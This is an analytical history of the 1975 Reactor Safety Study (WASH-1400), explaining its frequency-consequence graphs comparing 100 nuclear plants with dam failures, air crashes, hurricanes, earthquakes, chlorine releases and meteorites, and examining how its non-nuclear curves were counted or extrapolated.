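# The Reactor Safety Study's Comparison of Nuclear Accidents with Dam Failures, Air Crashes and Meteorites

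## What the Reactor Safety Study compared and how to read its figures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often cited by its report number, WASH-1400, is a United States government estimate of how often nuclear power plants would have accidents and how much harm those accidents would do. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work from 1972 to 1975. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes the 1975 study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that examines the probability of an accident and its possible consequences. The technical work is in a main report and eleven appendices. A separate twelve-page Executive Summary presents the results to general readers and includes three graphs comparing the predicted toll of 100 nuclear plants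 with the toll of air crashes, dam failures, fires, hurricanes, earthquakes, meteorites and other hazards.

### Origin and scale

The study began under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a new agency that only regulated it, took over the study. About 50 commercial plants were then running in the United States. They had accumulated some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without releasing a significant amount of radioactivity. That record was too short to show how rare serious accidents were. It was consistent with a rate of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, but would also not have been very surprising at a rate of one in 500. Because there were no such accidents to count, Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk.

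Earlier attempts to estimate the risk of reactor accidents had gone badly, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock (2021). In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that a very severe accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but it had no method for estimating how likely such an accident was. An update in the mid-1960s produced worse consequences because reactors had grown, and the AEC did not publish it. Two attempts to attach probabilities to the update gave very different results. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, could set the upper limit no lower than one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other attempt gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff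 thought the estimates were useless.

The unpublished update became a political problem when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for it. The AEC refused, but agreed to prepare an entirely new version, which would include probabilities so that readers could compare nuclear power with other technologies. The engineer Chauncey Starr had argued for such comparisons in 1969, believing they would win over a public he considered irrationally anxious. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a one-page history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes clear that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Not everyone inside the agency was confident that the methods were ready. Stephen Hanauer, the technical adviser who met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the work, asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

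The AEC first expected the study to need a few staff members and a budget of about $200,000. It ended up taking three years and 70 person-years of work by about 60 people plus consultants, and it cost roughly $4 million. Saul Levine of the AEC managed it day to day. About ten of the participants were AEC employees, and the rest came from national laboratories, universities and private firms, including Boeing, which supplied expertise in tracing how component faults combine. The University of California, Los Angeles, worked on the non-nuclear risks. A draft came out in August 1974 and drew about 90 letters of comment, and the final report followed in October 1975. The team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and multiplied the averaged result by 100, the number of plants it expected to be operating by about 1980.

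### Reading a frequency-consequence curve

An average does not show how bad a nuclear accident could get, which is what people most want to know. Rasmussen's team illustrated this with two imaginary hazards, one causing an accident every year that kills one person and the other causing an accident once in 10,000 years that kills 10,000. Both average one death a year, yet society generally views the single large disaster as worse. To show the size of events as well as their frequency, the team drew frequency-consequence curves, which plot how often per year an event is expected to cause at least a given number of deaths or amount of damage. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer had already used a similar graph in 1967, setting a limit for reactors by plotting the probability of accidents against the radioactivity they released.

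In the two graphs of deaths, the horizontal axis runs from 10 deaths to 1,000,000. The vertical axis runs from ten events a year at the top to one in ten million years at the bottom. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The values vary too widely for ordinary axes. If a bar one metre high stood for an event that happens every two years, the bar for an event that happens once in 100,000 years would be a fiftieth of a millimetre high.

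Each point on a curve answers the question of how often an event kills this many people *or more*. For 100 reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these values:

- 10 or more deaths: once in 30,000 years
- 100 or more deaths: once in 100,000 years
- 1,000 or more deaths: once in 1,000,000 years

An accident that kills 2,000 people is counted in all three lines, so such a curve can never rise as it moves to the right. Subtracting one line from another gives the frequency for a range. Accidents killing at least 10 but fewer than 100 people have a frequency of 1/30,000 minus 1/100,000 per year, or about once in 43,000 years. Between 100 and 1,000 deaths, the reactor curve falls by a factor of ten, the same factor by which the toll rises. Past 1,000 it falls faster, and it stops at 3,300 deaths, the largest toll the team calculated, with a frequency of about once in ten million years.

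"Once in 30,000 years" is a rate, so it doesn't predict when an accident will happen. The team warned that an event expected once in 10,000 years on average could still occur in the present century. If 100 plants operate for 30 years, the once-in-30,000-years rate gives about one chance in 1,000 of an accident with ten or more deaths.

The vertical gap between two curves at a fixed number of deaths shows how much more frequent one hazard is than the other, and the horizontal gap at a fixed frequency shows how much larger its disasters are. Because the axes are logarithmic, large differences look small. Four steps on the vertical axis span a few centimetres in print but represent a factor of 10,000.

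Notes under the graphs give uncertainty factors for the values. Multiplying and dividing an estimate by its factor gives the range in which the true value is thought to lie. For the reactor curve, the factor is 5 on probability and 4 on the number of deaths. The estimate of once in a million years for 1,000 deaths therefore ranges from once in 200,000 years to once in five million. For the other hazards, according to the notes, the frequency of the largest recorded event could be anywhere from one-twentieth of the plotted value to 5 times that value.

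The graphs and all the comparisons that follow count only early deaths, those that occur within about a year of the accident. Radiation can also cause cancer deaths over the following decades, which the team estimated separately. According to a footnote in the Executive Summary, the graphs omit these latent deaths because the other hazards kill at once and no comparable data existed on their long-term health effects.

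### The three graphs and the table of individual risks

Figure 1-1 covers what the team called man-caused events. It has curves for air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures and chlorine releases, and the curve for 100 nuclear plants is far below them. Figure 1-2 shows the same reactor curve with curves for natural events, namely tornadoes, hurricanes, earthquakes and meteorites. The meteorite curve runs close to the reactor curve.

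Figure 1-3 plots property damage instead of deaths, from $1 million to $100 billion, and combines the other hazards into two curves, one for natural events and one for man-caused events. The reactor damage consists of the cost of moving people away from contaminated land, cleaning the land, and keeping radioactive food and water from reaching anyone, because an accident would not physically damage anything beyond the plant site. The team expected accidents at 100 plants to cause damage of about $1 billion or more once in 10,000 years, and a worst case of $14 billion once in ten million years.

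A table accompanying the graphs lists an individual's chance of dying from various causes in a year, based mostly on 1969 statistics. Motor vehicles killed 55,791 Americans that year, a chance of 1 in 4,000. The chance is 1 in 10,000 for falls, 1 in 100,000 for air travel, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for accidents at 100 reactors.

The team calculated that last number in the main report. It multiplied the early deaths in each possible accident by the accident's probability and added the products, which gave an average of 0.003 deaths a year for the whole fleet. It then divided by the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a reactor site, because it expected no early deaths farther away. For the other rows of the table, it divided by the entire population of about 200 million. Doing the same for reactors would have made the chance more than ten times smaller, so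 the choice of denominator did not make nuclear power look safer. The result is still an average over 15 million people at 68 sites and does not describe the risk to someone living beside a particular plant.

### Where "10,000 times" comes from

The Executive Summary states that non-nuclear events are about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. It also states that nuclear plants are about 1,000 times less likely than other sources to cause comparably expensive accidents. It puts the chance that one of 100 reactors will have an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance that a meteor will strike a US population centre and kill 1,000.

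The summary refers readers to the first two graphs for the figure of 10,000 but does not show the calculation. Readers can roughly reconstruct it from a later table that lists the average frequency of major disasters. The first three columns below reproduce that table. The last two, which are not in the original, divide each frequency by the frequency for 100 reactors.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths | Times likelier than reactors (100+) | Times likelier than reactors (1,000+) |
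|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years | 50,000 | 500 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 years | 1 in 120 years | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 5 years | very small | 20,000 | – |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years | 5,000 | 20,000 |
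| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 1 | 1 |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 1 | 1 |

Excluding meteorites, the ratios range from 500 to 50,000, with a median of about 8,000, so "about 10,000" is a fair round number for a typical single hazard. It is too high for some hazards, by a factor of 20 for air crashes that kill 1,000 people and by a factor of 10 for toxic gas, and too low for all the hazards combined. Events killing 100 or more people happen about 1.2 times a year in total, about 120,000 times the reactor figure. Events killing 1,000 or more happen about once in 13 years, about 75,000 times the reactor figure. The table has no row for dam failures, although Figure 1-1 has a curve for them.

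A similar check supports the claim about property damage. According to the main report, the United States had had four hurricanes in the billion-dollar range in 20 years and could expect a billion-dollar earthquake about once every 50 years. If a reactor accident of that cost happens once in 10,000 years, such hurricanes are 2,000 times as likely and such earthquakes 200 times as likely.

These ratios depend on the number of reactors as well as on their safety. The table compares every flight and every hurricane in the country with 100 plants, so 1,000 plants with the same accident rate per plant would narrow each gap tenfold. The team objected to extrapolating in this way because later reactors would be safer. With the stated uncertainty factor of 5, the ratio of 10,000 could be anything from 2,000 to 50,000, and even the low end leaves reactors far below most of the other hazards. The comparison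 would fail only if the reactor frequencies were wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands, or if the graphs left out more deaths than they included.

The summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report calls the risks from reactor accidents "comparatively small". The team added that it had not judged whether those risks were acceptable, and left that decision to "a broader segment of society".

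### Counted, extended and calculated curves

The curves rest on different kinds of evidence, although they look alike. For air crashes, fires, explosions, tornadoes, hurricanes, earthquakes and dam failures, the team started by counting past disasters and dividing by the years of record. They then used extrapolation to extend the curves beyond the largest recorded events, sometimes guided by a separate estimate, such as one for an aircraft falling on a crowded stadium. The reactor and meteorite curves contain no counted deaths. The team calculated the reactor curve from the failure rates of components and adapted the meteorite curve from a published prediction of impacts. For chlorine, they combined the recorded frequency of railway tank-car ruptures with a model that produced nearly all the deaths, since accidents of this type had killed one person in 50 years.

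The difference matters most in the table's column for 1,000 or more deaths. Of the hazards listed, only hurricanes had killed that many people in a single event in the American records the team used. The entry for explosions relies on a worldwide list, whose largest event killed 1,100 people. The table omits dam failures, though one had killed about 2,000 people at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889. It includes air crashes, fires, earthquakes and toxic gas, but none of these had killed 1,000 people in a single event in the United States during the period covered, and neither had a reactor accident.

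## Hazards counted from disaster records, and the curves extended beyond them

Chapter 6 of the main report contains the lists of disasters and the arithmetic behind the curves, with hurricanes as the worked example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 51 major hurricanes that struck the United States from 1900 to 1972, ranked by the number of people they killed. Five killed more than 400 people. Dividing 5 by the 73 years of records gives 0.068, so the team plotted a point at 400 deaths and about 0.07 hurricanes a year, or one in 15 years. Thirty-two hurricanes killed 11 or more people, which gives a point at 11 deaths and 0.44 a year. Repeating the division at other death tolls produces the rest of the recorded curve.

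The frequencies in the Executive Summary's table of major disasters can be checked against this list. Thirteen of the hurricanes killed 100 or more people, or one every 5.6 years; the table gives one every 5 years. Only two killed 1,000 or more: the Galveston hurricane of 1900, with 6,000 deaths, and one in September 1928, with 1,836. That is one every 37 years, compared with one every 25 years in the table.

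The count gives a frequency of one in 73 years for a hurricane as deadly as Galveston's. The team thought the true frequency was probably lower, because forecasting and communications had improved so much since 1900. But they thought such a disaster was still possible, because a hurricane in 1969 had killed more than 300 people and the population of the eastern states was growing. They extended the curve past 6,000 deaths on this reasoning, calling the extension a reasonable estimate without claiming high precision.

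### What a small count can show

Counts of rare events vary by chance, so a period that includes one great hurricane may have been lucky or unlucky. To put limits on this, the team treated disasters as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If *r* is the number of recorded events that reached a given toll, the limits on the estimated frequency are:

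- Upper limit: multiply the frequency by χ²(0.95, 2*r* + 2) / 2*r*
- Lower limit: divide the frequency by 2*r* / χ²(0.05, 2*r*)

Here χ²(*p*, *k*) is the value that a chi-square variable with *k* degrees of freedom falls below with probability *p*. Loosely speaking, the true frequency has a 5% chance of lying above the upper limit and a 5% chance of lying below the lower one.

For a single event, *r* is 1. The upper factor is 9.49 / 2, or 4.7, and the lower factor is 2 / 0.103, or 19.4. The same numbers follow from a simpler argument. If the true rate produced an average of 4.7 events in the period, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one or none. If the average were about one-twentieth of an event, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing any. One event like Galveston in 73 years is therefore compatible with a true frequency between once in 15 years and once in 1,400 years.

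The factors shrink quickly as the number of events increases. With five events, the upper factor is 2.1 and the lower one is 2.5. With ten events, both are below 2, and with 50, both are 1.3.

Every counted curve rests on a single event at its largest recorded toll, so the uncertainty factors for a single event apply there. The note under the published figures gives these factors, rounded to 5 and 20. The team says the smallest tolls on each curve rest on roughly 50 events, which would make the error there about 30%. The hurricane list does have about 50 entries, but only seven of the 14 earthquakes and six of the eight dam failures in the team's tables killed ten or more people. So the earthquake and dam curves are already uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction at ten deaths, where the graphs begin.

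The factors account only for chance variation in a small number of events. They also assume a constant rate over the whole record, as Coppola and Hall (1981) point out in *A Risk Comparison*, an update of Chapter 6 that the NRC commissioned from Brookhaven National Laboratory. This assumption is doubtful for hurricanes. Coppola and Hall drew one curve from the storms of 1900–1977 and another from those of 1938–1977. In the shorter record, fewer storms killed 100 or more people and none killed more than 750, although hurricanes were about as frequent as before. Coppola and Hall attributed the lower death tolls to better tracking and warning.

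Rasmussen's team knew that old records could be misleading. They used only the years 1952–1972 for hurricane damage, because coastal property had risen so much in value. For deaths they kept the full 73 years, which include two storms that killed more than 1,000 people, both before 1930. The statistical factors don't account for better warnings, which would make the old death rates too high, or for the growing coastal population, which would make them too low.

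They also assume that nobody chose the period with the events in mind. The hurricane list begins in 1900 and the dam list in 1889, each the year of its largest disaster. The hurricane data came from a government publication on storms of the twentieth century, so the starting date probably wasn't chosen to include the 1900 storm. But if the list had begun in 1901, its largest death toll would have been 1,836, and 6,000 deaths would have been far out on the extended part of the curve.

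### Where the records stop

Beyond the largest recorded event, the note under the figures gives no uncertainty at all. The records stop at very different tolls, and the team had different grounds for going further:

| Hazard | Record used | Largest toll in the record | Basis for the curve beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | US, 1900–1972 | 6,000 | Trend of the recorded points |
| Dam failures | US, 1889–1972 | about 2,000 | Trend, plus a calculation for 10,000 deaths |
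| Explosions | World, 1925–1971 | 1,100 | Trend, plus the amount of explosive material shipped and stored |
| Earthquakes | US, 1900–1972 | about 750 | An estimate for Los Angeles, plus foreign earthquakes |
| Tornadoes | US, 1925–1971 | 689 | No figure given for 1,000 deaths, only "very small" |
| Fires | US, from 1900 | 602 | Trend of the recorded points |
| Air crashes | World, 1960–1973 | 200 at most | One estimate of aircraft hitting crowds |
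| Chlorine releases | US, 50 years | 1 | A model of tank-car ruptures |

Chapter 6 describes the curves as observations "plus some small extrapolation". That is fair for hurricanes killing 1,000 people, which had happened twice, but not for air crashes, where the curve had to be extended from fewer than 200 deaths to 1,000.

Of the 44 explosions on the worldwide list, 22 took place in the United States, so the team drew the American curve by keeping the shape of the world curve and halving its frequencies. This adds another assumption, that American explosions are about as deadly as foreign ones.

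### Air crashes

The team counted 67 major air crashes worldwide between 1960 and 1973. Forty killed between 50 and 100 people, 21 killed between 100 and 150, and six killed between 150 and 200. Sixteen of the 67 happened in the United States. For that country the team gave these rates:

- More than 50 deaths: 1.2 crashes a year
- More than 100 deaths: 0.47 a year
- More than 150 deaths: 0.11 a year

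The Reactor Safety Study presents these rates as an analysis of the American data, but they do not look like counts, because 0.11 a year over 14 years makes one and a half crashes. All three rates are very close to a quarter of the worldwide rates, and 16 is about a quarter of 67, so the team probably scaled down the world record as they did for explosions. This makes little difference at 50 deaths, but at 150 it means that the American curve depends on six crashes, most of them probably abroad.

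Almost everyone who died in these crashes was on board. The team noted that a curve of such deaths should stop at about 350, the capacity of the largest airliners. A collision between two aircraft can kill more, as one between two jumbo jets did in the Canary Islands in 1977. The limit also does not apply to deaths on the ground. Four of the crashes had killed five or more people there, and one had killed 71.

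To go beyond 350, Rasmussen's team used *Airplane Crash Risk to Ground Population* (March 1974), by David Okrent and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Okrent's group had estimated the probability that an aircraft would fall on a large gathering, such as the crowd at a football stadium or racetrack, and the number of people it would kill. Rasmussen's team added one point to represent these estimates and extended the curve to it. They considered this reasonable because the country had so many theatres, shopping centres and stadiums.

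The Executive Summary's figure of one crash in 2,000 years with 1,000 or more deaths therefore comes from a model of aircraft hitting crowds. Crash records provide the rate at which aircraft fall, but no data on what happens when one hits a full stadium. At 1,000 or more deaths, air crashes are only 500 times as frequent as reactor accidents, the smallest gap in the summary's table apart from meteorites, which it puts level with reactors. If the model's frequency were ten times too high, the correct ratio would be 50.

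### Dam failures

The dam curve starts from eight American failures that killed 2,919 people in total. *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure* (Graham, 1999), written for the federal Bureau of Reclamation, has a list that differs from the team's in several places. Graham investigated every American dam failure that killed more than 50 people and every fatal one after 1960.

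| Failure | Reactor Safety Study | Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Johnstown, Pennsylvania | 1889, about 2,000 deaths | 1889, about 2,209 |
| Walnut Grove, Arizona | 1890, 150 | 1890, 70 to 100 |
| Mill River, Massachusetts | 1894, 143 | 1874, about 138 |
| Austin, Pennsylvania | 1900, 8 | 1911, at least 78 |
| St. Francis, California | 1928, about 450 | 1928, about 420 |
| Yuba City levee, California | 1955, about 38 | – |
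| Baldwin Hills, California | 1963, 5 | 1963, 5 |
| Buffalo Creek, West Virginia | 1972, 125 | 1972, 125 |

The Mill River disaster falls outside the period. The entry for Austin probably results from confusion with the dam at Austin, Texas, which did fail in 1900. The team also missed some failures, including Swift Dam in Montana, whose failure killed 19 people in 1964, and Canyon Lake Dam in South Dakota, which failed during a flood in June 1972. About 165 people died downstream of Canyon Lake, but Graham attributes only 33 of those deaths to the dam's failure, because many of the victims would have died in the flood anyway.

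The team's list has five failures with 100 or more deaths in 84 years, or one in 17 years. Graham's figures leave three, or four if Walnut Grove killed 100 people, which is one in 21 to 28 years. This change is smaller than the uncertainty in a count of five, so the mistakes have little effect on the curve. The errors persisted in a longer list by Coppola and Hall, which has the Mill River failure twice, under 1874 and 1894. They concluded that the additional data did not significantly alter the dam curve and reprinted the original study's curve.

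No American dam failure had killed 10,000 people. For that toll the team made a separate calculation:

20 dams × 1/10,000 failures per dam per year × 0.5 = 1/1,000 per year

The team wrote that the country had "over a hundred" major dams and that "at least 20%" of them had large populations below, so its figure of 20 dams is a minimum. The 20% comes from another UCLA study, *Estimates of the risks associated with dam failure*, which the team cited under Okrent's name and a library catalogue lists under Ayyaswamy (1974). The team also took from this study, written for the Atomic Energy Commission, the estimate that one failure could kill between 1,000 and 100,000 people. By the mid-1980s, according to Graham, the United States had about 5,459 dams more than 15 metres high.

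The failure rate of one in 10,000 per dam per year comes from *Divergent Public Attitudes Toward Nuclear and Hydro-electric Plant Safety*, a paper that P. F. Gast of Argonne National Laboratory presented to the American Nuclear Society in June 1973. Rasmussen's team cited the rate without showing how Gast had obtained it, and it is low compared with other estimates. The American rates collected in Water Power Magazine's *Frequency of occurrence of dam failures reported in the literature* run from 2 to 7 in 10,000. With those rates, the calculation would give a disaster with 10,000 deaths once every 140 to 500 years. A major dam above a city might be better built and maintained than the average dam in such surveys, which would be a reason to use a lower rate, but the team did not make this argument.

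The factor of 0.5 has no source. The team assumed an even chance that a failure would kill 10,000 people. Fewer than 4% of dam failures cause deaths, according to the National Performance of Dams Program, a dam-safety research programme at Stanford University. That figure covers dams of all sizes, including many with nobody living below them, so it can't simply replace the 0.5. A better test is the Baldwin Hills failure, which is on the team's own list. According to Graham, 16,500 people were in its path. They had 78 minutes of warning, and five died. At Buffalo Creek, where no warning came before the failure, 125 of 4,000 died. Even when many people live below a dam, the death toll depends heavily on warning time and on the depth and speed of the water. If only one failure in 20 killed 10,000 people, the calculated frequency would fall to once in 10,000 years.

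The team wrote that their result "agrees quite well" with the extrapolation of the recorded failures. This agreement is weak support for the result, because other reasonable inputs would raise it several-fold or lower it tenfold. The agreement also depends on how steeply the team drew the curve. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the five failures that killed at least 125 people reaches 10,000 deaths at about once in 200 years, five times the calculated frequency. The record has only one failure near its top, which is too little data to determine which slope is right.

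Even so, dams remain above the reactor curve. Once in 10,000 years is still 1,000 times the frequency that the team calculated for the worst reactor accident, which would kill 3,300 people. But the frequency of dam failures with large death tolls was much less certain than the comparison implied. According to a May 1980 letter to Commissioner Victor Gilinsky in the records of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), there were still essentially no risk estimates for large hydroelectric accidents, although the letter writer expected the risk to be significant.

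### Earthquakes and chlorine

The deadliest American earthquake on the team's list, in San Francisco in 1906, killed about 750 people. The team raised the earthquake curve above the historical counts because far more people lived in California by the time of the study. They then extended the curve using a federal study of Los Angeles, which estimated that an earthquake expected there about once in 100 years would kill 10,000 to 20,000 people. That frequency is close to one earthquake in 73 years, the rate based on San Francisco, but the estimated death toll is at least 13 times as high.

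From there the curve extends to about 100,000 deaths. The team pointed to foreign earthquakes, including one in Tokyo in 1923 that killed 143,000 people, but acknowledged that building codes differed too much to apply such tolls directly. They also cited the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, which almost caused the Van Norman Dam above Los Angeles to fail. The team thought a failure could have killed 70,000 people or more. According to the *Van Norman Complex Retrospective Risk Evaluation* (2022), much of the embankment slid into the reservoir, and what remained stood only about five feet above the water. The case supports the team's view that an American earthquake could kill tens of thousands. It also shows that the hazards overlap, since the same flood could count as an earthquake disaster or a dam failure.

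Adjusting for population made the earthquake curve more realistic, but also less of a direct record of past earthquakes. The Executive Summary gives a rate of one earthquake with 1,000 or more deaths in 50 years, and there had been none in 73 years. At that rate, the chance of such a gap was about 23%, so the record neither contradicts nor confirms the estimate.

There were almost no recorded deaths from chlorine spills to adjust, although a railway tank car lost all or much of its load at least once every ten years. Another UCLA study, by J. A. Simmons and colleagues, calculated the possible effects of such a spill, assuming that a car would release 90 tons of liquid chlorine and that accidents were equally likely anywhere along the routes. It applied Ohio's population densities to the whole rail network and used average wind and weather in the eastern states to estimate the area that would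 receive a lethal dose.

The first version of the model left out evacuation and produced deaths "far in excess of actual experience", according to Coppola and Hall. The UCLA group then added evacuation, but this significantly reduced deaths only in the largest accidents, because the model included a delay before people left. The group estimated the uncertainty of its accident frequencies at a factor of ten. The note under the Executive Summary's figures omits this estimate and covers only the largest recorded event of each hazard. The largest recorded chlorine accident killed one person, which is below the graph's starting point of ten deaths.

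### The missing correction on the published figures

In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to assess the study. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) records that a number of reviewers had asked the study team to correct the way two of the study's graphs, Figures 1-1 and 1-2, indicated the transition from "experienced to extrapolated risks", and that the team did not do so.

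Lewis and colleagues cited the episode as an example of an inadequate response to responsible criticism. They were assessing how the team had handled comments, and wrote that they neither endorsed nor contradicted the individual comments they cited. In this case the reviewers had a good point. Readers could see from the figures that dam failures with 10,000 deaths were more frequent than any reactor accident, but could not reliably tell that the largest American dam failure had killed about 2,000 people and that the frequencies of deadlier failures were estimates.

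Correctly marking which parts of the curves were counted and which were estimated would not have changed their order. At 100 deaths, the non-nuclear frequencies come mostly from records. The American lists contain 13 hurricanes and three earthquakes of that size, while the team estimated one such reactor accident in 100,000 years. Even divided by 20, the counted frequencies would be more than 100 times the reactor estimate. At 1,000 deaths and above, the marking would have shown readers that most of the comparison was between estimates.

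Coppola and Hall redrew the comparison in 1981, using solid lines for recorded events and dashed lines for extrapolations and predictions. The chlorine and reactor curves are dashed because they are predictions.

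## The meteorite curve and where its numbers came from

The meteorite curve has a single source, a December 1968 report (SC-RR-68-388) by V. E. Blake of Sandia Laboratories, which did research for the Atomic Energy Commission. Blake worked in Sandia's Aerospace Nuclear Safety Department and usually studied the danger from nuclear power units falling out of orbit. Blake (1967) explained how to estimate that danger in *Aerospace Nuclear Safety*. An analyst traces every path from the launch to an injury, multiplies the number of people exposed on each path by the path's probability, and adds up the products. One flight had more than 900 paths. The problem is much like estimating the danger from meteorites, because a power unit that falls at random can also land almost anywhere.

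### From falling bodies to deaths

A prediction of meteorite deaths needs three quantities: how often bodies of each size arrive, how large an area each one destroys, and how many people are in that area. They combine as follows:

Frequency of *N* or more deaths = the sum, over all sizes, of (arrivals per year × the share of places where a body of that size would kill at least *N* people)

*Estimate of the Hazards to a Nuclear Reactor from the Random Impact of Meteorites* (Solomon, Erdmann and Okrent, 1975) gives an idea of Blake's arrival rates, because it used his "method and statistics" to calculate the chance that a meteorite would wreck a nuclear plant. For a target of 10,000 square feet, it put the chance of a hit by a meteorite weighing more than a pound at 1 in 230 million a year, which amounts to about 2,400 such meteorites a year over the whole surface of the Earth. Only those heavier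 than 100 pounds were very likely to do serious damage, which reduced the chance to 1 in 1.4 billion.

Bodies large enough to destroy a town are far rarer. In *Comments on "Estimate of the Hazards to a Nuclear Reactor"*, Fliegel and Hulman (1975) of the NRC's staff applied the same rates to an area the size of the United States. Their figures imply that a body of 2,800 tons or more would strike that area about once in 2,000 years, and one of 173 million tons or more once in 2.5 million years.

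The death toll from meteorites depends as much on the area destroyed and the number of people in it as on how often meteorites arrive. In 1908 a body exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened 1,200 square miles of forest, according to SpaceNews (2002). The forest held hardly any people, but the same body could have destroyed a city elsewhere. At the average population density of the United States in 1970, about 57 people per square mile, an area of that size would have held nearly 70,000 people.

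### Two adjustments for the United States

Blake's predictions covered the whole world. Rasmussen's team kept his death tolls and divided his frequencies by 16, because the United States has 6% of the world's land. This shortcut assumes that the United States is about as densely populated as the rest of the world, which was roughly true in 1970, when it had a little under 6% of the world's population.

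Scaling by land area leaves out impacts at sea, although most of the Earth is ocean and a large meteorite that falls there can send a wave onto the coast. Solomon and his colleagues thought that such waves barely changed the danger to a coastal reactor. Fliegel and Hulman replied in March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared, that this estimate was probably too low by orders of magnitude. They guessed that the risk was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million per plant per year, at least 50 times the figure they were criticising. They added that engineers were far from confident of even the order of magnitude, and that they themselves knew of no documented wave caused by a meteorite.

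The second adjustment added a property-damage curve, which Blake had not estimated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report assumes the same ratio of damage to deaths as in earthquakes, but that ratio varies widely. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 caused $480 million of damage and killed 58 people, or about $8 million per death. The federal estimate for a great earthquake in Los Angeles works out to roughly $300,000 per death. The choice of ratio made little difference to the published comparison because billion-dollar hurricanes are so frequent that meteorites hardly affect the combined curve for natural events.

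### Why the meteorite and reactor values match

The Executive Summary gives the same two frequencies for meteorites and for 100 reactors, and remarks that the values for 1,000 deaths coincide. The match at 100 deaths was new in the final report. Rasmussen and Gey (1974), in *Une évaluation des risques dus à un accident dans les installations nucléaires*, a French digest of the August 1974 draft, give the earlier values:

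| Deaths | 100 reactors, 1974 draft | 100 reactors, 1975 report | Meteorites, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 2,500 years | 1 in 30,000 years | – |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

In the draft, a reactor accident was ten times as likely as a meteorite to kill 100 people. Over the following year the team revised the reactor calculation and left the meteorite values alone. The two hazards have no physical connection, and the resulting match would disappear if the country built 300 plants of the same kind instead of 100. Rounding also makes a match more likely, because both sets of values are whole powers of ten, so two frequencies that differ severalfold could appear in the table as the same number.

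The match between the reactor and meteorite curves also does not hold above 3,300 deaths, where the reactor curve stops. A meteorite impact has no comparable limit, since a large enough body could destroy any city.

According to the Executive Summary, some of its probabilities are for events nobody has ever observed, and the team calculated these with techniques similar to those it used for the reactors. This is broadly accurate, since both calculations multiply the frequency of an initial event by the chance that people are in its way. But readers who take meteorites as a familiar, well-measured standard of rarity will misunderstand the comparison, because it compares one untested calculation with another.

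The historical record could not have tested the meteorite curve. If an impact killed 100 Americans once in 1,000 years on average, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none in 200 years. The absence of such a disaster therefore fits a rate of once in 1,000 years about as well as the published rate of once in 100,000. According to *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a body about 10 metres across and weighing several thousand tons passed through the atmosphere above Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming on August 10, 1972, while the study was under way. It burned for 101 seconds and narrowly missed the ground.

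The notes under the graphs give no error range for meteorites either, because their range for non-nuclear hazards covers only recorded events. The Lewis review said the reactor values needed a wider range, which would make the coincidence even less meaningful.

### How the comparison changed in retelling

The Executive Summary compares two kinds of mass disaster in the whole country, but later writers turned this into a comparison of one person's chances. Partridge (1980), in *The Strange Saga of the Rasmussen Report*, a handout for a university course, says perhaps the summary's most famous claim is that a person is about as likely to die from a nuclear plant mishap as from a meteorite. An article in Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, goes further, saying the summary "absurdly" claimed that a person was more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor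 accident. The summary contains neither statement.

A straight line through the study's two published meteorite values, extended in both directions, gives an average of about 0.01 deaths a year in the United States. For a population of 200 million, that is a chance of about 1 in 20 billion per person each year. The study's figure for people living near reactors, 1 in 5 billion, is four times as high. Averaged over all Americans, the reactor figure falls to about 1 in 67 billion, roughly a third of the meteorite figure. Partridge's "about equal" is therefore close to what the curves imply, although which risk is larger depends on whether a person lives near a reactor.

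Nuclear Monitor's version is wrong because it replaces death with harm. According to the Executive Summary, people near reactors had a 1 in 75 million chance per year of being injured in a reactor accident. That is more than 200 times the chance of death by meteorite derived above, even without counting later cancers.

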